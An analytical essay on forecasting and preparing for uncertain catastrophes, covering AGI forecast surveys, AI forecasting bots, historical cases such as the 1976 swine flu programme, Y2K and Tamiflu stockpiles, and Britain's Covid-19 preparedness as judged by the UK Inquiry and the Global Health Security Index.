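Forecasts of AGI have changed faster than most governments could revise a plan. Sarma and colleagues compare similar surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. A planner who relied on these surveys would have expected 38 years to prepare in 2022 but only 24 a year later.

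The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year it was asked. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116, or 69 years later. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the two milestones, but Sarma and colleagues also present it as evidence that framing strongly affects answers. A forecast date is of little use to planners unless they know how the survey defined the milestone.

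Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have generally moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's test for AGI is easier to meet than many definitions. Some individuals have moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

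Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier AGI dates more reliable than any particular date, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. However, forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be related. An older study of 95 predictions found that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and of people whose predictions had already failed. Forecasters also seemed to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. The 2023 survey fits that pattern, but the latest Metaculus date does not.

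Sarma and colleagues found no resolved forecasts of AGI's arrival, so nobody has a track record on that question. Narrower predictions have come due, and in several cases AI progressed faster than predicted. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions its author made in mid-January about what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate already looked too low.

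Because the dates are so uncertain, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. They also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the outlook, since an official cannot judge from a probability alone whether acting would help.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems now forecast events over the next few months about as well as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual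 bot.

Other comparisons also suggest that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which uses the institute's own set of questions. An AI also won the summer Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says it has not seen AI match them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads over AI on Metaculus, but those leads had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

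Good Judgment is right that Metaculus's questions are too short-term to support broad conclusions. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 contest concerned events between January and May. Success over a few months is weak evidence about forecasts for the next few decades, partly because much less changes in a few months. Developers can also use hundreds of results each season to improve their bots. Some give a bot only the information available before a past event, see how well it would have done, and adjust it. This would be hard to do for 25-year forecasts, because the recent text used to train an AI describes what happened.

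Checking forecasts of rare threats takes even more data. In the worked example, the specific project is worthwhile if threat A has a 2 per cent chance of happening, but not if it has a 1 per cent chance. Testing whether a forecaster can tell those probabilities apart would take roughly a thousand resolved forecasts of about that size. The events would happen about 20 times at 2 per cent and 10 times at 1 per cent, a large enough difference to notice. With a hundred forecasts, they would happen about twice at 2 per cent and once at 1 per cent, and luck could easily account for the difference. A contest can collect a thousand resolved forecasts about the next few months, but not about separate catastrophes over the next 25 years.

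Short-range forecasts can still help a planner decide when to act. A program that monitors the news continuously may detect an outbreak or a military build-up sooner than an official would, which makes it safer to wait for a warning before acting.

### Forecasting a class of event and its details

It is easier to forecast a kind of event than its exact form, because each added detail makes the forecast less likely to be right. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the chance of an epidemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 at about 1 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over 20 years. If a planner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the next one will come from a particular family of viruses, the chance of an epidemic from that family in those 20 years is about 5 per cent. If the planner also has to name the right decade, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

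General preparation requires a forecast of the class of event and its likely effects. A hospital that expects many patients with breathing difficulties can train staff and buy oxygen without knowing which virus will be responsible. Before Covid-19, British planners expected influenza, so they had the class right but an important detail wrong. But a class can be too broad to be useful. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, Tetlock gives "there will be conflicts" as a ten-year forecast that is safe only because it is obvious. A government could not use such a forecast to decide whether to buy ships or hire translators.

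Threat-specific preparation also depends on getting the details right. In the worked example, both projects cost the same, but the specific one averts half the loss from its own threat, while the general one averts a fifth of the loss from any threat. If the specific project is useless against other threats, it does better only if it was built for the right threat in more than 40 per cent of the cases where a serious threat arrives. By the rough estimate of q above, the nuclear specialists would have been well over this threshold at 74 per cent, and the border specialists just under it at 37 per cent. But the nuclear specialists would have needed a separate project for each country they warned about, at extra cost.

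Preparation also depends on timing. Planning a stockpile that expires after five years requires a forecast accurate to within about five years, which the AI surveys cannot provide.

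## Past preparations for threats that did not arrive as expected

Forecasting scores show whether people saw an event coming but little about what became of their preparations, so researchers have to study individual cases to find out. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 leads on past efforts to deal with a problem a decade or more in advance. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each, scoring it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how early people acted, how novel the threat was and how little feedback they got along the way. A high score means a case resembles current work on AI risk, whether or not the effort succeeded.

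AI Impacts had earlier studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts on nuclear weapons, which it scored at 7.24 for comparison. No case scored higher, and the average was 5.6. The cases differed from AI work mainly in how much people could learn as they went. Before Katrina, planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars while they fortified the Alps. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common even where people expect none, in which case AI researchers will get some too, or that AI may be unusual in this respect.

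AI Impacts calls the scores highly subjective, and more than half the cases had an upper estimate above Szilárd's score. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of weights, because acting early and lacking feedback together make up about two-thirds of the total. The runner-up, with 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance. Doctors had reported resistant staphylococci in 1942, so Fleming was describing a problem that had already begun, although the survey dates his warning to more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria.

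### Szilárd and the German bomb

In 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's investigation, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

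After fission was discovered in late 1938, Szilárd persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results so that Germany could not use them. The withholding largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

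Szilárd and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such weapons were feasible. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits their letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. MIRI is more doubtful, because the committee that Roosevelt set up in response doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. MIRI works on AI risk and might have welcomed a clear success story, which makes its doubts more credible. Germany never built the bomb that Szilárd feared. If the letter did matter, it helped produce an American bomb, whose use Szilárd later opposed. Warnings can speed up the technology they are about, and people have raised the same concern about AI safety research.

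### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the US health secretary, explains why this caused alarm. The virus had passed from person to person, and people under 50 had no specific antibodies to it. Experts also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

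A committee of outside experts met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent but did not discuss these figures. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended producing enough vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone before winter. President Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had suggested waiting for more evidence before using the vaccine.

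Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for handling injury claims. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Nine states briefly stopped vaccinating after three elderly people with heart disease died soon after getting their injections at a Pittsburgh clinic. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine.

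In late November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) reported 99 cases in vaccinated people by 22 December, six of them fatal. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) gave a fuller count of 532 cases among the recently vaccinated by the end of January. Some of these people would have developed the syndrome anyway, and the study estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases in 40 million. Neustadt and Fineberg's estimate of one death per 2 million vaccinations implies about 20 deaths.

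The pandemic never came. That autumn, investigators found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that some response was bound to follow the outbreak. They mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines, whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it to people. The manufacturers had just finished making vaccine for the next winter and had to restart quickly to produce another. But officials could have stored the new vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak, before giving it to anyone. In July, after months without new cases, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the assistant health secretary, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Since nobody had given Ford a probability in March, he could not see that it had fallen. Neustadt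 and Fineberg recommend asking at the start what evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision, which they had helped carry out. Officials feared that once the virus began to spread, it would move faster than any vaccination campaign. Sencer and Millar think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, but accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate.

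The disagreement is mainly about how many deaths waiting would have caused. Some sceptical state officials said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. Suppose that, in a pandemic, this delay would have led to 5,000 deaths, and that vaccinating early causes 20. Vaccinating early then saves lives on average if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.4 per cent. Every estimate in the committee's range was well above that, so on these numbers Sencer's plan was defensible in March, even counting a side effect that officials had not expected. By October the chance may have been below 0.4 per cent. Experts estimated probabilities that autumn, but only for an academic study that played no part in the decision.

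The programme damaged the CDC's reputation, and Sencer lost his job. It also produced a better system for detecting side effects. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, the experience of 1976 led to closer monitoring when countries vaccinated against another swine-origin virus in 2009. Time's *Study Finds Small Risk Of Guillain-Barre Syndrome From H1N1 Vaccine* reports an added risk in the United States of 1.6 cases per million vaccinations, about a sixth of the 1976 figure.

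Some of the immunity carried over as well, because the 2009 virus closely resembled the one from Fort Dix. Wang, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Neutralizing Antibodies to Pandemic 2009 H1N1 and Recent Seasonal H1N1 Influenza A*, tested stored blood samples from the 1976 vaccine trials and found that 77 per cent of those taken after vaccination neutralised the 2009 virus, compared with 2 per cent of those taken before. McCullers, Van De Velde and colleagues (2010), in *Vaccinees against the 1976 “swine flu” have enhanced neutralization responses*, also found that people vaccinated in 1976 responded better to the new virus.

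Much of this advantage had disappeared by the time it was needed. In more recent samples, Wang and colleagues found neutralising antibodies in 83 per cent of 23 people who had received the 1976 vaccine and 68 per cent of 19 people of similar age who had not. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Later infections and seasonal vaccines had probably protected many of the second group.

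### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. People knew when the problem would arrive, but not how many systems would fail or how much damage the failures would cause. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports the official American estimate of $200 billion worldwide, half of it spent in the United States. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* gives a world total of $300 billion to $500 billion.

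The Y2K bug caused few problems. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* lists late Medicare payments, credit card customers billed twice, trouble with emergency telephone lines in some cities and a fault in a spy satellite system. Senator Bennett, whose committee had monitored the preparations, thought the spending was well worth it. A House subcommittee also concluded that the federal share had not been wasted. But Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that the subcommittee did not investigate waste and based its conclusion on companies having spent heavily too. That is weak evidence, because companies had heard the same warnings as the government.

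Countries that had spent little on Y2K preparations provide a better test of whether the spending was needed. In 1999 governments warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia and withdrew some embassy staff, according to the economist John Quiggin's *Y2K*. But Russia, China and small African nations had few problems, The Irish Times reports in *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* calls the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

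The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replies that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Countries that spent little also benefited from other people's spending, since software companies could send corrected programs to customers everywhere. The column *Rankin On Thursday* points out that The Gambia did have major problems. This shows that the fault was real, but not that fixing it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

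Schools and small businesses in rich countries are a fairer comparison, because they used much the same computers as better-prepared organisations nearby. Many had done little to prepare, and they too avoided disaster. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30 per cent of failures would happen before 2000, as computers began to process later dates, so the lack of serious incidents in 1999 was an early sign that the danger was smaller than people feared. In March 1999 the Australian Treasury told the cabinet that the economic effects would probably be small, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

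In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concludes that most Y2K spending was unproductive or misdirected, and argues that in most cases it would have been better to "fix on failure", or repair systems when they broke. This argument is convincing for a school's accounts or a shop's stock records, but less so for a power station or a hospital, where the first failure could kill someone. The experience of schools is also weak evidence of how power stations and hospitals would have fared without repairs. The Y2K work left organisations with newer equipment and a better idea of which systems they depended on. Within a month, witnesses were asking Congress to fund a similar effort on computer security.

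### Stockpiles of oseltamivir

In the mid-2000s, governments feared that H5N1 avian influenza, which had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, would start to spread easily between humans. A vaccine would take months to produce, so many countries stockpiled oseltamivir, an antiviral that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Britain spent £424 million on it, and the United States spent more than $1.3 billion on influenza antivirals.

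A different virus, H1N1, caused the 2009 pandemic, which was much milder. Time reports 12,470 American deaths. Oseltamivir was active against the new virus, so the stockpiles were still usable. This was partly luck, because nearly all the seasonal H1N1 viruses circulating in the United States the previous winter had been resistant to the drug. Britain gave out more than a million courses of antivirals through a telephone and internet service.

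The benefits of oseltamivir are disputed. In 2014, after years of trying to obtain full trial reports from Roche, Tom Jefferson and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that across 20 trials, the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. When taken as a preventive, it roughly halved the chance of developing symptoms.

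Most people in those trials were otherwise healthy and had seasonal influenza, so the trials provided little evidence about deaths in a pandemic. Another 2014 study, by Stella Muthuri and colleagues, covered about 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic. Patients given drugs of this type had about 19 per cent lower odds of dying, but doctors had chosen whom to treat, and Roche funded the study. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues combined 15 trials of outpatients and again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

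The planners had expected the wrong influenza virus, but that mistake did little harm. A drug that averts 2 per cent of the harm from either the expected virus or the one that arrives works equally well against both, yet the stockpile may still be a poor purchase. Governments could have reduced the risk of a poor purchase without a better forecast, by insisting on seeing the full trial reports before they bought the drug.

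Britain later wrote off £74 million of its oseltamivir because the health service had kept poor records of how it was stored. The rest was no use against Covid-19 because the drug targets influenza viruses. The dispute did strengthen the campaign for companies to release full trial results, and in 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the reports that companies submit with new medicines.

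### The preparedness paradox

When a preparation works, little harm occurs, and people may decide there was never much danger. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, a flood embankment can keep a town dry for so long that residents think the land is safe and developers build on it.

The paradox is a good reason not to dismiss the year 2000 repairs just because little went wrong. But the same reasoning can protect useless preparation from criticism, because its supporters can take credit whenever nothing happens. Suppose an observer considers three possibilities before the date of an expected disaster, and then the date passes quietly:

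| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real and the preparation works | 40% | 50% |
| The threat is real and the preparation fails | 20% | 0% |
| There is no serious threat | 40% | 50% |

Supporters and sceptics can both correctly say that the quiet outcome makes their view more likely, but it gives no reason to prefer one view to the other. Choosing between them requires evidence that would differ depending on which is true.

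Comparing places that prepared with places that did not can help show whether preparation prevented a disaster. In 1976 Delaware vaccinated about 80 per cent of its adults against swine flu and New York City only about 10 per cent, but neither had an epidemic, nor did countries without a vaccination programme. The vaccine therefore cannot explain why the pandemic never came, and the programme cannot be defended by the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a threat look exaggerated. The comparison is less clear for the year 2000 problem because the places that did little were often less exposed or used software that others had repaired. Healy and Malhotra reduced the problem of unequal exposure in their study of American disaster spending by following the same counties over time.

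Testing the preparation directly can also help. A company could have set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired computer system to see what broke, and many engineers kept records of the faults they found. If organisations had published these records, outsiders could have judged how much damage the repairs prevented. Anderson (1999), writing three weeks before the deadline, complained that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share their findings. Drug trials can similarly test a stockpiled drug by comparing treated and untreated patients, without waiting for a pandemic. For a threat that would strike everywhere at once, such tests may be the only evidence available, but they show only whether the preparation would work, not whether the threat was real.

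### Which cases people remember

The cases that people study are not a fair sample of past preparations. The swine flu programme involved a president, a paralysing side effect and a feared disaster that did not happen. The New York Times published an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco" within a week of the programme's suspension. Sencer and Millar say that many people believed the programme had cost $1.9 billion, because newspapers had reported the total of a larger spending bill. The programme later became a teaching case at Harvard's Kennedy School, and a former student, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2020), calls it perhaps the most memorable in the core curriculum.

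The attention a case gets has little to do with its cost. The United States spent roughly 700 times as much on the year 2000 problem as on the swine flu programme, but Slate notes that the Senate committee's final report avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent.

AI Impacts found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for suggestions. These methods are likely to find cases that someone has already made into a story. They tend to miss supplies that expired unused and spare equipment that was moderately helpful in a different emergency.

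This selection bias can make preparation look much better or worse than it is. Suppose that 20 out of 100 preparations help against an unexpected threat and 80 do not. If historians write about half of the successes and one in sixteen of the failures, readers will find ten successes and five failures, and may conclude that preparation helps against unexpected threats two-thirds of the time. If historians instead write about a larger share of the failures than of the successes, readers may underestimate how often it helps.

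Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing cases before knowing how they turned out. For instance, they might follow every preparation in a government's budget for a particular year. They would still have to decide when to stop. Anyone who stopped following the 1976 vaccine in 2000 would have missed the antibodies that neutralised a new virus in 2009.

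## What Covid-19 showed about national preparedness

Covid-19 tested nearly every country's preparations at once, so the evidence extends beyond the cases people remember. In Britain, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and question ministers has traced what the country had prepared and what it then used. Statistical studies have compared deaths in nearly 200 countries with scores for how prepared each seemed.

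### The two scenarios in Britain's plans

Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, government risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Officials put its likelihood at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three pandemics in the 20th century.

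The assessments used a reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each kind of risk. Infectious disease had two, and in 2019 they looked like this:

| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed success in stopping the spread | None | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |

By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 British deaths involving Covid-19, even with lockdowns and vaccines. That is over 1,000 times the number in the new-disease scenario and about a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

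The health department based the new-disease scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. It used the SARS figures even though its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had said in 2013 that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Planners assumed the influenza scenario was representative enough to cover every larger outbreak. This left no scenario for a new virus that was not influenza but spread just as widely, and no department had to work out what it would need if one came.

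The rules for choosing scenarios don't explain the gap. In 2019 officials excluded risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year or two, and a coronavirus pandemic would surely have met that threshold. Officials had also been warned about relying on single scenarios. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, reported concerns that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

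The assessments also gave false reassurance about SARS itself, repeatedly stating between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for it. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from two public health agencies, one for SARS and one for a related disease. Hallett was not satisfied that the national plan had ever existed.

### Why Britain had no plan to stop the spread

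Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. In 2020 that would have meant up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy called for services to be able to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It stated that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and that local measures to slow it would have little success nationally.

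The people planning for a large outbreak did not expect to stop it, so they had little reason to build a system for testing and tracing millions of people. Officials did expect tracing to work against diseases like SARS, but only in small outbreaks, and they did not plan for large ones. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the health service commissioned four centres in England for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each.

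In February 2016 an exercise called Alice came close to exposing the problem. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and up to 650 contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and did not complete the work on quarantine.

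South Korea responded to MERS by developing a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, which helped it find and isolate people with Covid-19 early. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing rapidly. In both places, preparation for one coronavirus helped against another, but laboratories were not the only reason for their success. Taiwan, for instance, also restricted international travel early.

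Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that failing to plan to stop the spread was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited and had not changed before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with the criticism. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed. He believed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to plan for everything else failing.

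### Whether planners could have expected it

Hallett rejected the claim by several witnesses and government departments that the pandemic was a "black swan", a catastrophe too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. SARS and MERS had shown that new coronaviruses could pass from animals to people and kill many of those infected. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed coronaviruses among the most urgent priorities for research and added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen that nobody had yet identified. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

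Whitworth was speaking with hindsight. The WHO's list is better evidence because it came before the pandemic, although it also named diseases that have not caused a pandemic since. Together, the warnings show that people could foresee a new respiratory virus spreading around the world, though not which virus or when, and that was enough to justify a scenario. Many of the scientists who studied such diseases already regarded a coronavirus pandemic as a threat, even though the officials who wrote the risk assessments had not listed it.

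Hallett accepted that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. She criticised the government for not having considered such an epidemic at all, which is a less demanding standard than the phrase "the wrong pandemic" suggests.

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the unit that produced the risk assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She replied that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. Officials were supposed to use the scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapt them quickly to the actual emergency. Developing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the Secretariat had.

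Pandemic planning was short of staff in 2018 and 2019, when the government moved people from it to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the Secretariat needed only one more scenario, not one for every conceivable disease. A scenario for a new virus that spread as widely as influenza would have led planners to consider whether to test and trace on a large scale.

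Some critics of the plans also support Hammond's principle of adapting capabilities. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that it was impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, and that generic capabilities mattered more. But the principle fails if the capabilities don't exist, and in 2020 Britain had no large testing system to adapt.

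### Which preparations Britain reused

Some of the work done before 2020 was useful against Covid-19, including some that had nothing to do with disease:

| Preparation | State before the pandemic | Use against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 influenza strategy | Never updated | Ministers abandoned it |
| Emergency legislation | Officials had drafted an influenza bill | Basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 |
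| Protective equipment | National stockpile | Used, but some places ran short |
| Testing and contact tracing | Suitable for small outbreaks | Government built a mass system from scratch |
| Quarantine | Planning on hold | No system ready |
| Operation Yellowhammer | Extra staff and medicine stocks | Staff available to join the response |

The strategy contained no plan for suppressing a virus, which is what ministers decided to do in March 2020. Officials described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and its text mentioned SARS as another disease it could be used for. But Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that the government improvised the lockdown, with no guidelines on when to impose one or what it should achieve.

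Officials drafted the bill after Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise in October 2016. It was easier to reuse for Covid-19 because in any pandemic, whichever virus is responsible, hospitals need extra staff and councils need help with large numbers of deaths.

Protective equipment also works against more than one virus, but it has to reach people and fit them. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said Britain never ran out nationally, although some places had shortages and staff sometimes had to use the wrong equipment. Hancock said it had been hard to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. These failures could also have happened in an influenza pandemic.

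Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, claimed that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to other work. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. But Dowden was defending his own department's work, and Yellowhammer had delayed much of the pandemic planning. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still incomplete, though Hallett thought the government would have missed its deadline for that work anyway. Nobody has calculated whether Yellowhammer improved preparedness overall.

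In these examples, preparation carried over when it addressed problems common to several emergencies, such as shortages of staff or medicine, but not when it depended on an assumption about how the disease would spread.

Transfer can't be calculated from the Inquiry's evidence, because Hallett did not estimate how many deaths each preparation averted. Britain's poor performance doesn't show that transfer was low either, because Exercise Cygnus had concluded that the country's plans could not cope even with a severe influenza pandemic. Suppose the plans would have averted 10 per cent of the deaths in such a pandemic and averted 5 per cent of those from Covid-19. If the two pandemics were equally deadly, transfer would be 50 per cent, yet the country would have done badly in both. Better preparation for influenza, the threat Britain had already identified, would have helped it more than a better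 forecast.

### What the government has changed

The government had begun to change its approach before Hallett reported. In 2021 it replaced its influenza board with one covering a broader range of pandemics, and opened a national centre to collect data during emergencies. The 2022 risk assessment included more generic scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. In its 2023 biological security strategy, the government promised regular exercises, a system for monitoring threats and a minister responsible for the work. Wormald said the department now thought less about plans and more about flexible capabilities.

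Hallett welcomed much of this but found it vague and slow. The government's 2022 resilience framework came with no new money, and some of its deadlines ran to 2030. The government had also not yet updated the 2011 strategy. She recommended planning for a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, bringing in outsiders to challenge plans, and creating an independent body to assess preparedness. She also wanted more "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. These studies are cheap and don't require anyone to predict the pathogen. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine of them, whereas its spending because of Covid-19 will probably exceed £376 billion.

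Hallett also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events can still be disastrous. This is hard to reconcile with Hammond's point about staff, because an office that can develop only a few scenarios has to leave most risks out and needs some idea of which are more likely.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland responded to its recommendations in January 2025 and sent progress updates that July and in January 2026. Progress reports are a weak test of readiness, since Britain had also looked very well prepared on paper in 2019.

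### Why the best-prepared countries seemed to do worst

Much of that reputation came from the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit and a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University. They used public information to give 195 countries a score out of 100, based on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments, and their wider political and social risks. *Health system resilience and pandemic response*, a comparison of four countries, reports that the United States scored highest, with 83.5, followed by Britain, with 77.9. China came 51st, with 48.2.

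Two years later the ranking looked badly wrong. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) pointed out that the United States had recorded more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. Britain had recorded seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome. Totals are a poor comparison because countries differ in population, but early studies of death rates also found that the index performed poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its deaths per million people up to July 2020, which means that countries with higher scores tended, weakly, to report more deaths. Most other published tests were also unfavourable, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries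 fared worse*.

One reason is that better-prepared countries count deaths more completely. Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in a country that records 90 per cent of these deaths, and 2,000 per million in one that records 10 per cent. The official figures will be 900 and 200, so the country with half the death rate will appear to have done more than four times worse. Higher-scoring countries also tend to be richer and have older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people.

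The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates across Britain and the larger European Union countries at several points in the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was minus 0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. The early studies had measured results before much of the pandemic had happened.

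### Adjusting for age and uncounted deaths

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both age and uncounted deaths in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They then calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate, and divided the estimated excess deaths by that number. A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as expected for its age structure.

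The correlation between preparedness and excess mortality was 0.11 before adjusting for age, too weak to distinguish from chance, and minus 0.39 afterwards. Ledesma and colleagues then also adjusted for income per person. They found that a preparedness score 5 points higher was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio of excess deaths to the number expected at American rates. For a country expected to have 10,000 deaths at those rates, that is 2,100 fewer deaths, though the plausible range is wide, from about 600 to 3,700.

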